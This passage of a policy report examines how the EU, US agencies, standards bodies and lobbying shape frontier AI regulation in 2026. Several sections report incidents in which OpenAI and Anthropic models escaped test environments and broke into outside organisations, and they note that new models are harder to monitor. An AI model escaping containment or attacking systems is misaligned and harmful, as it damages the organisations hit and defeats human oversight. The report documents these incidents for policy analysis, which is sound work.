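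On Friday 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models broke into three organisations during tests. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

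According to Virkkunen, both companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. This was partly because the companies themselves did not always know what their AI agents were doing, which limits what a duty to report can reveal.

In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* reported that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission had publicly confirmed using only the first of its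 five steps, and had not announced any decision against a developer or any fine under the act's rules for general-purpose models.

#### Does the act cover internal testing?

A formal case would have to settle whether the AI Act applies to the incidents at all, since the models were under test when they escaped and the act contains exemptions for research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree on this. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the act could apply because the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them.

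If the Commission's argument fails, EU law will have much the same gap as California's SB 53, which did not cover the Hugging Face attack. If it succeeds, EU law will apply to some development work in other countries, at least when the developer also sells in Europe. That would considerably extend what a government can do through access to its market.

#### Few staff, but an early stage

The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official gave slightly different figures to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*: of the AI Office's 145 staff, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph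 cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The staff shortage could limit the Commission more at later stages of enforcement. Testing a frontier model takes far more work than sending a questionnaire, and the Commission must complete an evaluation before it can tell a company to reduce a systemic risk. A few dozen people can evaluate only a limited number of models, and developers release new ones every few months.

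Still, four months without a fine is weak evidence about the Commission's resolve. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X within months. Its early cases led to no fines in the first year, but platforms began to take their duties more seriously. For AI, the Commission describes informal dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

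Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, the Commission has until the beginning of February 2027. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would fall just within that period.

### What the Omnibus changed

The EU relaxed another part of the act six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

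The amendments delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, those used where mistakes could seriously harm people. The European Commission says the rules for AI in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products such as lifts and toys begin on 2 August 2028. ComplexDiscovery reports that EU countries also have until 2 August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for trying out new AI.

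The Omnibus also made the act stricter in two ways. First, from 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Second, it expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect company premises and interview people, according to the Mondaq commentary.

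EU institutions gave two main reasons for the delay. The Commission wanted technical standards and other support to be ready before the rules applied, which is reasonable because companies can't follow unfinished standards. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, emphasised competitiveness and legal certainty. According to ComplexDiscovery, Arba Kokalari, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, presented simpler rules as a way to keep technology companies building and staying in Europe. Industry lobbying may also have contributed.

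Kokalari's argument reflects the fear of losing business that makes governments reluctant to go first. But the Omnibus mostly loosened rules on how people use AI. It kept the duties for general-purpose models and the date their enforcement began, although international competition is fiercest over those models. A likely explanation is that the EU finds it easier to be strict when foreign companies bear much of the cost. Many European businesses would have had to comply with the high-risk rules, whereas most frontier developers are American.

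### What going first has cost

In a summary of their article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game between governments and companies. In the "local" game, a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then choose to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either strengthens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and in the end a company can leave the market. The possible outcomes are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

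By this account, the EU is somewhere between compliance and partial evasion. Most of the largest developers have signed the Code of Practice, but more than 30 companies have received formal questions about copyright rules that had already applied for a year. Whether the EU moves towards full compliance depends on whether the government steps up enforcement, which is its next choice in the game.

Companies have also pulled back from Europe, though more by withholding products than by leaving entirely. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models there, citing legal uncertainty. These examples give some support to the claim that companies sometimes withhold AI from Europeans, but they come without an estimate of how much Europeans lose as a result.

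There are also reasons to be cautious about the companies' explanation. Lancieri and colleagues were writing in the first half of 2025, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began that August. Meta and Apple may have been preparing for those duties, but they also had to consider the EU's privacy law and its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies treat competitors. A company that wants lighter rules also has an incentive to blame regulation for a delay it might have chosen anyway.

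A convincing study would compare the launch dates of the same products in Europe and in similar markets, before and after the act, and separate the act's effect from that of other laws. For investment, it would test whether the gap between the United States and Europe grew faster than would be expected without the act, because the United States already attracted far more money before the act existed.

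The evidence on relocation is weaker still. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that looser American policy may encourage companies to move operations to the United States, and Kokalari is concerned about keeping companies in Europe, but both are describing what might happen rather than moves that have taken place. Frontier developers have less reason to relocate than either argument implies, because most are already outside Europe and a company that moved would still be subject to the AI Act if it continued to sell there.

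A company could avoid the AI Act's obligations by leaving the European market, but the leading developers have not left. Stan reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI evidently still had many users in Europe two years after the AI Act entered into force. However, a company can stay in the market but offer fewer or older products there.

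Going first has probably delayed the release of some products in the EU. The largest developers have not abandoned Europe, which was the more serious fear. But the Commission has not yet removed a model from the market or fined a developer under these rules, and companies could reconsider staying once it does.

### Have the rules spread beyond Europe?

The EU would have a stronger reason to go first if other countries ended up with its standards. This can happen without a treaty through what scholars call the Brussels effect, in which companies follow strict EU rules everywhere because it's cheaper than maintaining several versions of a product. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched its chargers to the USB-C connector worldwide after the EU required it.

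The Brussels effect is one of four outcomes in the "global" game, in which several governments and companies compete. In the other three, governments keep different but compatible rules, agree to harmonise them, or diverge so far that companies need a separate product for each market. Loose differences between national rules let companies exploit the weakest ones, but strict national control splits the world market and raises costs.

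Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments see AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They expect "strategic fragmentation" instead, in which countries would insist on their own rules for inputs such as training data and computing power, and cooperate only where it brings them real economic benefits, often within groups of allies.

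The signatories of the Code of Practice are some evidence against this prediction. Five large American companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to follow this European document on how to manage the risks of their models, as did France's Mistral. According to Soares, X accepted only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign, though both still have to comply with the act.

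Signing the code doesn't prove that a company changed its practices. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy almost two years before the EU's duties began, so the code may largely describe what some companies already did. The Commission says its technical dialogues with providers aim to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't identify any practice that a company changed as a result, in Europe or elsewhere.

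There is still good reason to expect some safety duties to spread beyond Europe. Apple can switch off a phone feature in Europe alone, but a developer that protects a model's weights from theft protects them for customers everywhere. A risk assessment made for the EU likewise describes the same model that Americans use, and anyone can read a published summary of training data. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for testing and security, which matter most for frontier risks, and weakest for product features and labels.

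In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Both companies had signed the code, and the duties had applied for most of a year. Signing the code was therefore not enough to prevent serious failures. The Commission could not yet enforce the duties, however, so the incidents are not a fair test of the act at full strength.

EU rules could also spread through other regulators. Christoph notes that the EU belongs to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. If the AI Office learns useful information about how companies test their models, regulators elsewhere could build on it. If the office mainly collects paperwork, he argues, the EU will have used up its credibility for nothing.

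### Pressure from Washington

In Barrett's theory, countries use trade penalties to bring outsiders into an agreement. The EU instead faces an outsider that threatens to punish it for binding companies. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. That case did not involve the AI Act, but the Commission would have to expect a similar reaction to a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against the two companies could increase tensions with the United States.

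The American government has opposed AI regulation on principle as well. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 1 September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He argued that policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as an entirely new problem.

Virkkunen, who attended the meeting, replied that the two systems are closer than they look. She told Axios that Europe regulates in advance while American protections often come through court cases, and that US states already have hundreds of rules. As an example, Stan's report on the exchange cites Meta's August settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which Meta agreed to restrict teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, two months later, fits her description better because it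 concerns a frontier developer. But court cases usually follow the kind of harm that the AI Act's testing duties are meant to prevent.

So far the pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting. It sent its first requests about a month after Trump's warning over the Google fine. It designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act the day before the Carolina Principles appeared, and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again in November. EU leaders also renewed their push for a global pact on AI after Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

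None of these steps cost an American AI developer much money. An order to withdraw a leading model, or a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, would be expensive and would give the US government a stronger motive to retaliate. The EU loses less from its restraint than the countries in the ten-country example do, because most of the developers it binds are foreign. That also makes it more dependent than they are on how a foreign government responds.

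## Can public buyers and standards bodies impose what legislatures will not?

The United States government opposes new AI regulation on principle, but it has been writing AI rules into its own contracts. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) expects federal oversight of frontier models to come through such contracts even if Congress passes nothing.

### How a purchase becomes a rule

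A purchase condition usually works in four steps:

1. The buyer puts a clause in the documents that invite bids, for instance a duty to report security incidents.
2. The bidder certifies that it complies or will comply.
3. The bidder supplies evidence, which might be its own documents, an outside auditor's report or the results of tests that the buyer runs.
4. If the evidence falls short, the buyer can reject the bid, stop paying or end the contract. If the certification was false, the company may also face a lawsuit.

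In the United States, the lawsuit would come under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The falsehood has to matter to the government's decision to pay, so agencies sometimes declare in advance that a requirement meets this test. Tillipman describes a Department of Energy letter that treats compliance with federal principles on "unbiased AI" as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid.

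The act punishes companies only for lying about their safety measures, so a company that truthfully reports weak ones faces no penalty under it. The clause therefore has to require specific measures. A court can easily establish that a company never ran a test it certified it had run, but would struggle to decide whether the company had made "reasonable efforts".

Agencies can also give a higher score to bidders that have been through a safety review, rather than making the review compulsory. Tillipman thinks this is often more effective at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate, and agencies can later make the review a minimum requirement.

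Procurement terms can reach companies that never sign a government contract. If a consultancy sells an agency a service built on another company's model, the consultancy is responsible for whether that model meets the terms, so it will demand the same commitments from the developer.

### What cybersecurity contracts achieved

American agencies have used contracts to improve their suppliers' cybersecurity for more than a decade. FedRAMP, a programme for approving cloud services, began as guidance to agencies. It became, in practice, a requirement for selling them those services, and Congress eventually wrote it into law.

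Change came more slowly through defence contracts. A 2010 executive order created common rules for sensitive but unclassified information. By the end of 2017, defence contractors holding such information had to meet 110 security requirements, but the Pentagon mostly relied on their own assurances that they did. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not meeting the requirements consistently. To fix this, the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. According to Tillipman, industry pressure narrowed the scheme and delayed it for years. It began to appear in new contracts only in November 2025, fifteen years after the executive order.

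Lawsuits filled part of the gap. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a whistleblower's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to the government. But such cases depend on an insider coming forward, usually long after the contract began.

This history suggests that contracts can create real obligations without a new statute, but that a company's own certification achieves little until somebody checks it. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so an AI clause would be of little use if nobody checked compliance for the first fifteen years.

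### The first AI clauses

The most important American clause is the one on large language models (GSAR 552.239-7001) from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. The clause shrank considerably between its two drafts in 2026.

| Version | When it applies | Some of its main terms |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Contracts for AI capabilities | A licence for the government to use the AI for any lawful purpose; a ban on foreign AI components |
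| June draft | Whenever a language model processes government data | No ban on foreign components; the model must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" |
| Final clause, issued 28 September | The language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes most of these changes. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA retreated from the sweeping licence in its June draft. The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual purchasing regulations, so that it could act before completing a formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that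 the rulemaking will follow and that the public will be able to comment.

According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a contractor has seven days to tell the government about any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails. The government may run automated tests of the model, including for safety, and can suspend its use at any time. Contractors must also report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that these duties can fall on a contractor even if another company controls the model.

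The clause does little of what binding limits would have to do. It protects the government's data and requires notice to the buyer when the product changes, but it does not require a developer to test a model before release or to stop training one that fails. GSA can also withdraw the deviation on its own authority, which makes it much easier to undo than California's SB 53.

California has also tried to use procurement to influence AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, signed on 30 March 2026, told two state departments to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Vendors would have to attest to their policies and safeguards in three areas, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California issued order on artificial intelligence procurement standards* (2026). The recommendations were due within 120 days, or by 28 July according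 to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* (2026).

Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls California's order legally modest because it asks only for recommendations that the state may later add to its contracting process. The July date therefore bound the departments but not vendors. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* is therefore premature in crediting the order with finally making AI guardrails enforceable.

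### Testing agreements and a secret benchmark

Federal testing of frontier models before release is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's standards agency, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, and developers may hand over models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Tillipman reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

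President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, creating a second process under the National Security Agency (NSA). Under this process, the government asks developers for access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. The order expressly rules out using this part of it to create a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

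The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even admit that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

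The voluntary process could become compulsory through procurement. A contracting officer who cannot test a frontier model will readily rely on the NSA's assessment, and may prefer bidders that have one. If enough officers do this, a developer that skipped the review could be shut out of federal business. Tillipman bases this forecast on FedRAMP and defence cybersecurity, and she cites no contract that already makes the review a condition. But the large developers' quick promises to cooperate are consistent with her forecast.

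If she is right, companies could lose business under a standard they cannot see. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests copying export controls, under which the government has long published the technical thresholds that trigger a review but kept its assessment methods secret. This seems a sensible compromise, because a developer needs to know which abilities will bring its model under review but does not need the test questions, which it could train its model to pass.

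CAISI would be the obvious agency to take responsibility for a public standard, but it has become less independent. Tillipman cites a report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A testing office that answers to the president's advisers can still worry developers, but foreign governments have less reason to trust its findings.

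The government also has stronger powers than procurement. None of the purchase conditions described here has stopped a frontier model for even a day, but De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a public buyer can also push a developer to loosen its limits. In negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic wanted to keep its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not accept limits set by a private supplier.

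On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that military contractors then had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so the company stood to lose far more than one contract.

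Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled largely for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had violated its right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in a case about a separate rule. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government, and Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

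Anthropic's victory gave it no right to sell on its own terms, and a buyer that dislikes a safety limit can still choose a supplier without one. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes Lin as writing that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that in a democracy, elected governments rather than companies should decide how an army operates, and that a supplier that can restrict its product in this way has some influence over military policy. But this argument is about who sets limits, and "any lawful use" sets none where the law has not caught up with the technology. GSA's March draft would have extended much the same principle to civilian purchases. A presidential memorandum in June goes further on the military side. Tillipman reports that it directs defence and intelligence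 agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms whose conduct shows a pattern inconsistent with its AI policies.

Public buyers within one country can make conflicting decisions. California's order requires the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply-chain risk designations and issue guidance for state purchases, according to the law firm Wiley's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026). The state could thus keep buying from a company that the Pentagon had excluded. Procurement is best understood as a way to advance the buyer's goals, and a government in a race may well want fewer restrictions.

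### Who writes the standards

Buyers and regulators usually rely on technical standards to define adequate testing. The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint body of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members are national standards organisations, and each has one vote, including those of the United States and China. These organisations nominate the experts who write the drafts. Many work for technology companies, because those companies can afford to pay for years of meetings.

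The committee works by consensus, which for ISO means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. Experts agree on a draft, national bodies comment on it, and the experts respond to the comments before a vote. At the later stages, at least two-thirds of participating members must approve the text, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. The process commonly takes about three years, and most frontier models are overtaken in less time than that.

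Consensus also affects what a standard contains. ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's best-known standard, appeared in December 2023. It requires organisations to manage AI through policies, risk assessments and regular reviews, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Anthropic announced its certification under the standard in January 2025, yet its Claude models broke into three organisations during tests the following year. The certificate gave buyers evidence that the company had a management process, but not that its models were safe.

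Better tests are beginning to appear. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful ends. Scale AI, which built the test with the American centre, ran it on about 30 frontier models. They usually answered even when they identified a question as open to misuse. To turn such a test into a limit, somebody still has to choose the score at which a developer must stop, and that is the decision a committee of competitors is least likely to agree on.

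#### How late standards delayed the law

Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have more legal influence than ISO. When the European Commission cites one of their standards in the EU's official journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. National standards bodies vote on the text, and larger countries' votes count for more. Consumer groups and trade unions can join the discussions but cannot vote.

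In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by the end of April 2025, fifteen months before the legal duties were due to begin. Their joint AI committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures, including the option to skip the final vote on a draft that had already passed an earlier vote, and aimed to finish by the last quarter of 2026. Because that was still after the legal duties were due to begin, the EU postponed the duties in the AI Omnibus.

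The AI Act did not make the delay inevitable. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and companies can comply with a law without a standard, though with less certainty and at greater cost. By waiting, the EU let private committees with no power over the law affect when it would apply. This is uncomfortable because some committee members work for companies that would benefit from delay. But the work is difficult and the original timetable was very short, so late standards need not mean that anyone was stalling.

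The EU did better with general-purpose models. It had independent experts lead the drafting of the Code of Practice instead of waiting for CEN and CENELEC, and the drafting took under a year. The code appeared in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began on schedule. Governments that want technical rules for frontier AI quickly would do well to copy this approach, then replace the code with a formal standard when one is ready.

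### Could several governments use the same clause?

No single government buys enough AI to set terms for the whole industry. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the $100 billion that a single future training run could cost by one projection. This compares a contract with an investment, so it indicates scale but doesn't estimate governments' share of revenue. A company would accept a good deal of paperwork to keep a $200 million customer, but it would be unlikely to give up its place at the frontier.

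Governments could increase their leverage by buying on the same terms. A safety test costs a developer about the same however many customers require it, so each additional buyer that requires it gives the developer more reason to comply. Suppose that complying with a safety clause costs a developer $300 million a year, and that each of six governments brings it $80 million in annual profit. If three governments insist on the clause, the developer would do better to refuse and lose $240 million, but if a fourth joins them, refusing would cost it $320 million and it would comply.

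Like the treaties in Barrett's model, the clause needs a minimum number of participants, and the remaining two governments can benefit from a safer AI model without requiring anything themselves. But a buyer gives up much less by joining than it would by restraining its own developers. It risks higher prices and a smaller choice of suppliers, and it can drop the clause at the next round of contracts if too few others adopt it.

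#### What trade rules allow

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members include the United States and the European Union, gives governments considerable room to adopt a common clause. Members must treat one another's suppliers fairly in the contracts it covers. Technical requirements should describe performance where appropriate, follow international standards where these exist, and avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to trade. Requiring every bidder to pass a test based on an ISO standard fits these rules well. The agreement also has exceptions for national security and public safety.

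Governments could share the safety and reporting terms, but a clause that favours domestic companies is much harder to share. GSA's clause directs contractors to maximise their use of language models developed and operated in the United States. If France and Japan copied it with their own names in place of America's, each of the three countries would steer its agencies away from the others' developers.

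China has not joined the agreement, so its agencies can buy on other terms. A shared clause would affect Chinese developers only if they wanted to sell to the governments using it.

#### Training as well as products

A contract or a standard can cover how a developer trains a model. GSA's clause already calls for reasonable efforts in how contractors "design, train, and configure" their models, though only for accuracy. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes during development. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that American agencies issued in October for incidents during training and testing. They include confirming that an AI agent is contained before it resumes work, which a buyer could already make a condition of sale.

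Procurement clauses are harder to apply to models the buyer is not purchasing. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets an agency set conditions on how a product was made, but they must relate to the subject of the contract, which rules out demands about a supplier's general policies. A European ministry could therefore require safe training of the model it was purchasing, but could not easily require it for every experimental model in the developer's laboratory. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested, so such a clause would probably not have covered them unless the ministry had bought one of them.

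American agencies have claimed more freedom to judge a supplier as a whole, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and this creates a difficulty for any foreign coalition of buyers. The appeals court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". If European governments demanded built-in restrictions on military use, an American developer that agreed could put its US defence business at risk. It might make two versions of the model, or refuse the European terms to keep the Pentagon as a customer. Requirements for secure training and honest incident reports are less likely to cause this conflict, because they leave the buyer free to decide how to use the finished model.

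## Do lobbying and elections undo commitments?

Governments that sincerely want to limit AI development may still back out. A government agency can drop a safety clause from its next round of contracts, and a legislature can repeal a law after the next election.

### Why governments back out

Lobbying can undo a commitment because small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a testing rule costs each of five AI companies $200 million a year and is worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The rule is well worth having, since the public gains $3 billion a year and the companies lose $1 billion. But each company would pay up to $200 million a year to get rid of it, while no member of the public would pay more than $10 a year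 to keep it.

The second is time inconsistency, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. A policy can be a government's best choice when it makes a promise but not when it has to act. Suppose a government loses 6 points in the year a limit takes effect and gains 10 the year after. Because it is always thinking about the next election, it counts anything beyond the current year at half its value. A year in advance, it counts the loss as 3 and the gain as 5, so it promises the limit. When the year arrives, it counts the loss as 6 and the gain still as 5, so it postpones the limit and promises it for the next year.

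Companies that expect a delay have less reason to prepare, and their lack of preparation then becomes an argument for the delay.

Colorado also replaced a broad AI law before it took effect. The state passed the law in 2024 and delayed its start until the end of June 2026. In May 2026, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving notice to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado was also facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department, so it did not replace the law only because it changed its mind before the deadline.

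### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly lobbied in Washington a few years ago. Their federal disclosures now show a steep rise.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), the second-quarter figures from Quartz (2026), and the latest from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

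*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The individual filings that Infobae lists add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, so the trend is more reliable than the exact total. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

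The digital industry's declared spending on lobbying in Brussels grew from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025) reports that ten companies account for €49 million of that. These figures cover all the industry's lobbying, including on privacy and competition law, so they overstate the money spent on AI rules.

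The companies involved could easily spend ten times these sums, which suggests either that more money would not help much or that they have better ways to gain influence.

Companies can use access to the president to lobby for looser limits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. The administration could loosen this limit without a vote in Congress because the Commerce Department handles export licences.

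Companies can also get a government to lobby for them. According to Chatham House, France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully pressed the EU to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, later called general-purpose models. The two governments had adopted a few companies' interest as national policy before the negotiations in Brussels ended.

### What the midterms showed

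AI money also went into the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks dominated the spending. The main figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
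|---|---|---|
| Funders include | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; other AI safety advocates |
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

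Leading the Future has a high success rate partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge analysed federal election records up to late October and found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. This was the biggest late bet, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

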